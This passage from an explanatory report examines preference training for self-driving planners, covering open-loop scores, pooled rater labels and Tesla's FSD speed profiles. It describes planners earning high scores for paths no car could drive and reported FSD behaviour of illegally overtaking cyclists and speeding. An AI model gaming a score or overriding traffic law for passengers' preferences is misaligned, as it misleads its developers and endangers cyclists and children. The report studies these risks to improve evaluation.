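The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) resembles PDMS in some respects. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classes RFS as an open-loop measure. RFS also ignores whatever the car does between its two checkpoints, and it doesn't change within the tolerances around each rated path. However, PDMS measures the path after a controller has driven it, whereas RFS scores the path that the planner requested, so a planner could earn a high RFS for a path that no car could follow.

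*NoRD* (2026) reports both a PDMS of 85.6 and an RFS of 7.709, but two scores for one finished planner can't show whether training on one measure improves the other. That requires a planner trained on raters' scores, such as DIAL, together with the version from before that training. The equivalent test would have three parts:

1. Engineers make pairs of plans that have the same RFS but differ in a way that should matter, such as a swerve at 4 seconds or half a metre less room for the cyclist. Raters compare the two without seeing the scores. If they clearly prefer one, RFS has missed something they care about.
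2. Software runs the plans from both versions through a model of the controller and scores the paths the car would actually follow. If the gain shrinks, part of it came from paths that the car can't drive.
3. Both versions drive the same scenes in closed loop, once with a tracking controller and once with playback. Raters watch the two drives side by side without knowing which version is which.

The last part needs human raters because RFS compares a plan with paths that raters scored from one recorded moment, and those scores no longer apply once the planner has taken the car somewhere else. At 18 seconds each, 400 comparisons for each method of execution would take about four hours in total. If raters chose the trained version 60% of the time with the controller and 40% with playback, its gain would have reversed, as Qwen-Drive's did.

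### What a developer should report after optimising a score

Zhu and colleagues end with advice on checking a score before and after training on it. Together with the other results, it suggests a short list:

- How the car carried out the plans, with closed-loop results for at least two methods of execution. One should be the controller that the real vehicle will use.
- The number of collisions and road departures before and after training. "111 road departures instead of 26" is much harder to overlook than a lower average.
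- Measurements of behaviour that the score ignores or cuts off at a threshold, such as jerk, clearance and wrong-way distance, for both the requested path and the driven one. The developer should choose these before training, to avoid reporting only the ones that improved.
- The effect of deliberate edits to plans, including any that should have lowered the score but didn't.
- Progress in the scenes that the planner passed, separately from the share that it passed.
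- Results from at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends.
- The spread over several training runs and repeated tests. The same planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points from one run to the next, which is larger than many published improvements.

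## Whose preferences should a vehicle follow?

Raters can judge which of two drives is better, but their answer depends on who they are. Behind the cyclist, the passenger may want to overtake, while the cyclist bears most of the risk and no rater has asked the cyclist. Other parties have a stake too:

| Party | What they may want behind the cyclist | How it could reach the planner |
|---|---|---|
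| Passenger | To arrive sooner, or to avoid a lurch | Ratings, takeovers, spoken requests |
| Owner | For a taxi firm, more trips an hour and few repairs | Settings for the whole fleet |
| Cyclist and oncoming driver | Room, and a car they can predict | No usual channel |
| Developer | Few complaints, takeovers and lawsuits | The choice of raters, instructions and reward weights |
| Public | Lawful passing | Traffic law, if engineers build it in |

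### Passengers' approval leaves out most of the cyclist's cost

Suppose a passenger gains 1 point from an overtake in time saved, and a cyclist loses 3 points in fright and danger. A considerate passenger might count the cyclist's loss at a fifth of its size. That passenger still values the overtake at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and gives it a good rating, although the two people together lose 2 points. Adding their points assumes that one scale fits both, which is debatable. But the overtake does more harm than good if each of the cyclist's points counts for more than a third of one of the passenger's.

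A reward model trained on such ratings learns the 0.4, however many passengers supply them.

Passengers' self-interest also protects some road users better than others. A head-on crash with an oncoming car would injure the passengers too, so they have their own reasons to dislike that risk. In a crash with a bicycle, the cyclist suffers nearly all the injury.

Engineers therefore have to account for how a pass affects the cyclist in some other way, such as a legal minimum clearance or an outcome reward based on the gap between car and cyclist. Waymo's raters deduct points for unsafe or illegal driving, so their scores partly reflect this effect, but they judge from the car's recording. Engineers could also show raters the pass from the cyclist's position, or ask cyclists to rate passes they have just experienced.

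### Pooling labels from people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns from people who want different things. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. When engineers pool labels, each rater's identity becomes hidden context.

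Suppose 60% of raters prefer an assertive car that overtakes and 40% prefer a cautious one that follows. If these are the only two plans, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the reward for overtaking higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. If the reference policy chose each plan half the time, a planner trained with a penalty of β = 1 overtakes 60% of the time, whoever is in the car. With β = 0.1 it overtakes 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer caution almost never get the plan they prefer.

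The labels also don't record how strongly each group feels. If overtaking is worth 1 point to each assertive person and −4 to each cautious person, its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, but the labels stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled labels makes the chatbot leave the grant out, and this omission barely helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the information. The researchers also caution that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

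With three plans, even the majority can lose:

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, assertive | Overtake | Follow | Hang back |
| 40%, cautious | Follow | Hang back | Overtake |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted reward ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative:

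- Overtake: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6
- Follow: (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7
- Hang back: (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2

Following ranks first, although 60% of the raters prefer overtaking. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people would choose following over overtaking, but only 40% would.

Following wins only because the options include hanging back, which nobody likes best. If engineers replace hanging back with squeezing past inside the lane, assertive raters put the new option second and cautious raters put it last, behind overtaking. Overtaking then beats following by 0.8 to 0.4. Engineers can therefore decide the result without meaning to when they choose which plans to compare.

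Borda count also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, drawing on voting theory. In the first example, if slightly more than a third of the assertive raters claim to prefer hanging back to following, overtaking wins. Hired labellers may have little reason to do this, but car owners would have more if their feedback trained the car they ride in.

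### Detecting the disagreement

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is a reward model that gives each option a range of values instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and assumes that

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean lead of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 gives 60%, and so does a lead of 1.27 with a spread of 5. To tell mild disagreement from strong, the model therefore needs comparisons with other plans as well.

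One test of the idea used chat answers. Raters had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward model didn't receive that information. The answers explained a 0.53 share of the variation in the model, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 in models trained on each half alone. The lower share correctly indicated that the model lacked information about how the pairs were judged.

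The team then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters might strongly dislike. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best model using this cautious scoring. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

This method would probably favour staying behind the cyclist, because many raters would give overtaking a low score. Nobody has shown that the method works on driving labels, and it can only detect disagreement among the people who supplied labels. If every rater is a passenger, the range of scores won't reflect the cyclist's objection.

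### One planner, a few styles, or one for each user

A single planner trained on pooled preferences is the easiest to test and needs the fewest labels. It is also the easiest for other people to predict, since a cyclist can't see which driving style a passenger has picked. The case for it is strongest for behaviour that mainly affects people outside the car, provided that the pool includes their preferences.

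Offering a few fixed driving styles works well when people disagree about comfort or pace. In the two-plan example, a planner strongly optimised on pooled preferences satisfies 60% of raters, while a choice of two styles could satisfy everyone. Basu and colleagues found that people often misjudge their own driving style, so it helps that they can switch back after a bad choice. Developers can also test each style separately, though verifying a collision risk below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 collision-free runs per style, or 15,000 for five styles.

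Fixed styles bundle preferences together, however. Someone who wants brisk lane changes but strict speed limits may find no style that offers both.

A planner fitted to each user could learn that combination, and also that the same person wants to go fast on a motorway and slowly past a school. Engineers couldn't run 3,000 tests on each of a million fitted planners, so they would need to verify limits that apply to all of them. Those limits also have to come from someone other than the passenger. If a passenger takes over whenever the car lingers behind a bicycle, a planner that learns from takeovers will start passing bicycles sooner.

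Limits don't remove the conflict either. If the minimum clearance is 1.5 metres, one passenger's car may always leave exactly that while another's leaves 2.5, so the cyclist's space depends on the passenger's preference. A sensible policy would personalise choices that mostly affect the passengers, such as where to park, and use one standard for how closely and how soon to pass a cyclist.

### The profiles that Tesla offers

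Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can drive to a destination but requires an attentive human driver. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page from the manual for the Model Y, lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | Tesla's description, shortened |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives at or below the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lane very little |
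| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes |

The car saves the choice to the driver's profile. None of the five descriptions mentions how much room the car leaves for a cyclist.

Earlier versions let owners set how far above the speed limit the car could go. According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6*, the scroll wheel now changes the profile instead, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Tesla still lists an adjustable speed offset in another edition of its manual, so the settings aren't the same everywhere.

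Some owners dislike the change. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, describes complaints that the Standard profile drives too fast, that the Mad Max profile sometimes drives below the speed limit, and that the profiles behave differently after updates. According to the same report, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called the old speed setting an "anti pattern" in August 2026 and repeated that the company wanted FSD to match drivers' preferences.

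### A setting is not evidence of RLHF

A driver who chooses the Mad Max profile selects behaviour that Tesla has already built, whereas RLHF changes the planner. Engineers could make a profile by training on preferences, by imitating faster drivers or by changing a few numbers in the software, and drivers would see the same menu in each case.

Tesla may be moving towards learning from individual users. In July 2026, 凤凰网's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had told an owner whose car kept leaving the fast lane that cars would start to remember a driver's interventions and adapt to individual preferences. The report adds that Tesla now asks drivers why they took over, which would make takeovers less ambiguous.

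Musk's and Elluswamy's remarks are reported second-hand, and neither specifies a training method. Remembering that someone prefers the left lane could mean saving a setting, choosing the closest of several learned behaviours or retraining a network. Only some of these methods would involve a reward model.

The clearest first-hand accounts of preference training come from research papers: TrajHF and DIAL (both involving Li Auto), VL-DPO (Waymo), and *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA). These papers show that the companies have worked on such methods, but not that they trained the planners in customers' cars this way. Only DIAL's reward came from people's ratings of particular paths.

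### Regulators hold the driver responsible

In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sought information about Tesla's "Mad Max" driver assistance mode after social-media posts about cars driving at higher speeds (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*). NHTSA said in a statement that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws (quoted in Claims Journal, 2025, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*).

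That inquiry is separate from a formal investigation that NHTSA had opened earlier the same month. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.88 million Teslas and 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It focuses on cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes, and also examines whether FSD acts too unexpectedly for the driver to intervene. A follow-up letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), lists violations at traffic lights and railway crossings, wrong-way driving and improper lane use, but not the choice of speed profile.

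TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that police in Colorado took the same position on responsibility when they stopped a Tesla driver at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the car, and the police replied that drivers remain legally responsible whatever assistance they use. This gives drivers a reason to choose a slower profile, but only if the profile reliably controls the speed. A journalist using the Standard profile reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

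johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) describes something close to the cyclist scene, from a road-safety group's test of FSD over about 400 km in Belgium in July 2026. On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists, FSD repeatedly tried to overtake them. In Brussels it broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested, averaging 44 km/h where it was speeding. The group also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, so a planner can usually treat cyclists considerately and still try to overtake them illegally.

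The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and the test was small. The results don't show how Tesla trained the system, but they do show why passengers' approval can't replace the law, since a passenger may see nothing wrong with a gentle overtake on a street where overtaking is banned.

A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, responded that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", according to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). Tesla had said earlier that month that cars using FSD match surrounding traffic and don't speed excessively. But if most drivers around a school are speeding, a car that matches their speed follows the drivers' preferences and leaves out the children's.

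That answer about responsibility also depends on having a driver. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency estimates that there are 1,000 of these robotaxis and has not yet decided whether to investigate. A robotaxi passenger doesn't control the speed, so the companies that build and operate the vehicle would have to be responsible for keeping to the limit.
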